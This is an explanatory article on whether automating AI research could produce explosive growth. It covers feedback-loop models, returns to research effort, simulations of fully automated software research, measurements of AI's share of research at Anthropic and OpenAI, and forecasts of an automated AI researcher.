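The speed-up also depends on whether the 80 percent refers to time or to the number of tasks. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks, but those tasks used to fill only half the working day, research can at most double in speed. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. That figure alone is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's research became. The speed-up could be more than fivefold if researchers find ways to replace slow work with work that AI has made much faster.

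Automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. If AI does its share instantly, automating 80 percent of the work makes research five times as fast, 90 percent makes it ten times as fast and 99 percent a hundred times. A company could therefore automate research steadily for years and see most of the acceleration near the end.

Partial automation also weakens the feedback loop. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the strength of the loop is the returns to research effort, r, multiplied by the share of research that AI does. Progress keeps accelerating only if the result is above 1. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, AI would have to do more than about 83 percent of research, and a share of 80 percent gives only 0.96. Research would still speed up while the share was rising, but that acceleration would come from the spread of automation.

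### How research in one field helps another

Most of the models so far have a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries in one sector speed up research in the others. This is the model's technological feedback loop. In its economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

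A simple version with two sectors shows why the links matter. Suppose that doubling the quality of either software or chips doubles the amount of AI research, because the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of human researchers is fixed, and the elasticity between tasks is 1. Growth then explodes if

r_s · a_s + r_h · a_h > 1

Here r_s and r_h are the returns to research on software and hardware, and a_s and a_h are the shares of that research that AI does. Suppose r_s is 0.8, as in computer chess, and AI does all software research. The software loop would die away on its own. But with an r_h of 5, the estimate for chips, AI has to do only 5 percent of hardware research to add another 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05.

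This works because a small improvement in chips gives AI researchers more computing power to run on, so they improve both software and chips faster. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the full model handles any number of sectors by using a grid of elasticities. This grid gives the values for the example when λ is 1.

| Change | Effect on the pace of software progress | Effect on the pace of hardware progress |
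|---|---|---|
| Software improves by 1% | +0.75% | +0.05% |
| Hardware improves by 1% | +1% | +0.85% |

Neither technology speeds up its own progress enough to accelerate alone, since 0.75 and 0.85 are both below 1. But if software improves by 1 percent and hardware by 0.28 percent, the pace of software progress rises by 1.03 percent and the pace of hardware progress by 0.29 percent. Each pace rises by a larger percentage than the technology itself, so growth accelerates. In mathematical terms, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the grid exceeds 1, and here it is 1.03.

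Davidson and colleagues use a model fitted to trends in AI progress to simulate fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The result makes an r below 1 for software much less reassuring. But the result depends on high returns in the other sectors, and the historical r of 5 for chips probably partly reflects progress in other fields, such as materials science. If the true value were 2.5, AI would have to do more than 8 percent of hardware research in the two-sector example. That share is still low, although automating 8 percent of chip design may be much easier than automating 8 percent of factory construction.

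The singularity itself is doubtful because, as Ord argues, it would require the time for each trip around the loop to fall towards zero fairly quickly. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each trip is shorter than the last, but it takes more than 12,000 of them to fill ten years, and only a finite number can finish by any given date. A company that always needed at least a month to train and install a new system could make at most 72 trips in six years.

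### Revenue, chips and the economic loop

A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, which lets it train better systems and run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth accelerates if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1. The first loop runs through software research. In the second, revenue pays for training chips and data, which improve the next model directly. In the third, revenue pays for the computing power used in research. If their strengths were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, no loop could keep progress accelerating alone, but together they could, because they add up to 1.1.

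World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the four economists behind the network model, reports that the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, or slightly more than tripled each year. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, most of the money so far has come from investors who expect future profits, and AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. The loop therefore depends partly on investors' confidence and could stall if they lost it.

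AI has had a weak effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI company can still grow quickly by taking a larger share of existing spending, but not indefinitely if the economy grows slowly.

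In a separate article, Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself once AI has automated the research. The estimates are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, which means making more chips rather than better ones. They rest on qualitative arguments. The loops Forethought considers most likely to last are also the slowest, because new factories take years to build.

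### A simulated year of fully automated research

The software loop could run fastest, and Davidson and Houlden simulate how far it might go. Their simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking. They assume that the number of chips stays the same and that the company never pauses to check that the new systems are safe or to help people understand them.

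Three quantities largely determine the result:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research effort.** This is the r discussed earlier, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before no further progress is possible.

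The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers gave estimates of the overall speed-up that ranged from 2 to 20 times. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a considerably larger total. Nobody has managed a laboratory with 900 times the usual amount of thinking, so the researchers had little experience on which to base their estimates.

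Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, matching three years of ordinary progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. The table shows the chances they obtained from many runs of the simulation.

| Amount of ordinary AI progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
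|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

One run uses roughly the median values and limits software efficiency to ten billion times its starting level. Efficiency doubled every three months before automation. After the eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. The doublings get slightly shorter until the seventh, which takes 10 days, and then lengthen as the software approaches its limit. Efficiency is a thousand times higher after three and a half months and a million times higher after about nine months.

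In this run, almost all the extra speed comes from the initial jump. If every doubling took 11 days, a millionfold improvement would take seven and a half months, slightly less than in the simulation. The feedback loop mainly keeps the initial speed-up from fading. If r were 0.6, each doubling would take longer than the last from the start, and a thousandfold improvement would take about nine months. Even then, progress would be far faster than it is now. The estimate of the initial speed-up therefore deserves as much scrutiny as r but has received much less.

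Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. In the median run, software passes that point after about five weeks. Davidson and Houlden expect several further tenfold gains, but they call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. They also note that it represents only the overall trend, not how AI systems would improve software.

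A more specific objection is that better algorithms may need more chips before they are of much use. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that many improvements in AI software help mainly large models. The efficiency of the main round of training has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system's ability equals the computing power used to train it multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until computing power also increases. AI systems doing research could then keep improving the algorithms without becoming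 more capable themselves.

Progress could also stall because AI is better at some kinds of improvement than others. Suppose a program wastes half the capacity of the chips it runs on. AI might quickly eliminate the waste, but this can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model cheaper to run, and less in developing new architectures. That could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the easily checked improvements run out.

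### What AI laboratories have measured

The simulations start with full automation, which no laboratory has claimed to have reached. Companies have measured and reported how much AI contributes to their research now. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the trend.

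Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also helps with the rest, but it doesn't do its share instantly, and people have to check the results.

The use of AI inside OpenAI has grown just as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, so agents may still use less than half of the computing power. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from a later OpenAI report, in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about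 $600 in late August. Both figures suggest that the researchers find AI valuable, but they measure how much the researchers use it, not how much more they discover.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is partial automation by OpenAI's own definition, and people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

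Studies of individual workers are hard to interpret because most rely on self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic estimate is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

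Choosing what to do next may be a better test of research ability than writing code. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's models from 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a less favourable result. AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, though the authors knew their own questions well enough to judge the answers better than most reviewers could.

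If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 or 15 points a year from 2024, and by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The rise has therefore been nearly steady. The index is an imperfect test of the feedback loop because chips and staff were also growing over this period, and because agents contributed little to the latest models, having only become useful a few months before their release.

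### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's index to estimate whether the loop could sustain itself without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1:

- **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
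- **The effect of software on ability.** If ability grows exponentially with the index score, each 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises it by about 6.5 percent.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the extra research effort that a company gets from one more point on the index. It is the least certain of the three.

The first two factors multiply to 6.5, so for the loop to sustain itself, the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

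To estimate the effect, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and AI had no clear benefit for engineers. The top score among the Claude models they consider has since risen by 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 percent. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Research effort also rises less than productivity on human tasks, because research needs computing power too.

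Multiplying their figures gives a strength of about 0.56. A loop that strong would still more than double the progress that comes from outside growth in staff and chips. If that growth produced one doubling of technology, the feedback would add 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. The table shows how the result changes with the estimate of how much AI has raised productivity.

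| Productivity gain since February 2025 | Gain per point on the index | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.0 |

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam says that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an explosion. According to the table, this would mean that AI has so far made researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey, so his view is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who use the highest available productivity figure and still get a result below 1.

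The conclusion that the loop can't sustain itself depends on which estimate of software progress is right, as well as on how much researchers exaggerate their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. With the same growth in research inputs, this would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 percent per point to about 7. A gain of 9 percent would then be enough for the loop to sustain itself.

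An average since February 2025 may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the last five of the 16 points produced one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain, each of those points added about 15 percent, which is close to the threshold. They expect the effect to keep growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

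Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60 percent that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. The paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

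These forecasts concern different events. Clark expects an AI system to build its successor without any help, but that successor could be only slightly better at building the next one. The experts and superforecasters forecast the speed of progress, which could triple because of investment in chips even if people still did much of the research.
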